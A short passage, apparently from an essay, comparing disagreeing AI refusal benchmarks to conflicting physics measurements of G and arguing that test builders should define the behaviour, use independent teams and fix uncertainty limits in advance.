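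The conflicting tests of whether models refuse harmful requests are closest to the unresolved cases, because it isn't clear whether some of the tests are faulty or "refusal" covers several different behaviours. Physicists at least agree that all 16 experiments on G are meant to measure the same number. The builders of refusal tests haven't agreed that they are measuring the same behaviour, or on when their results are consistent enough to use. To set conditions like those for the kilogram, they would need to name the behaviour, require tests from separate teams with different scoring methods, and set the largest acceptable uncertainty and disagreement before anyone saw the results. They would also need to decide what users should do in the meantime if the tests still disagreed.
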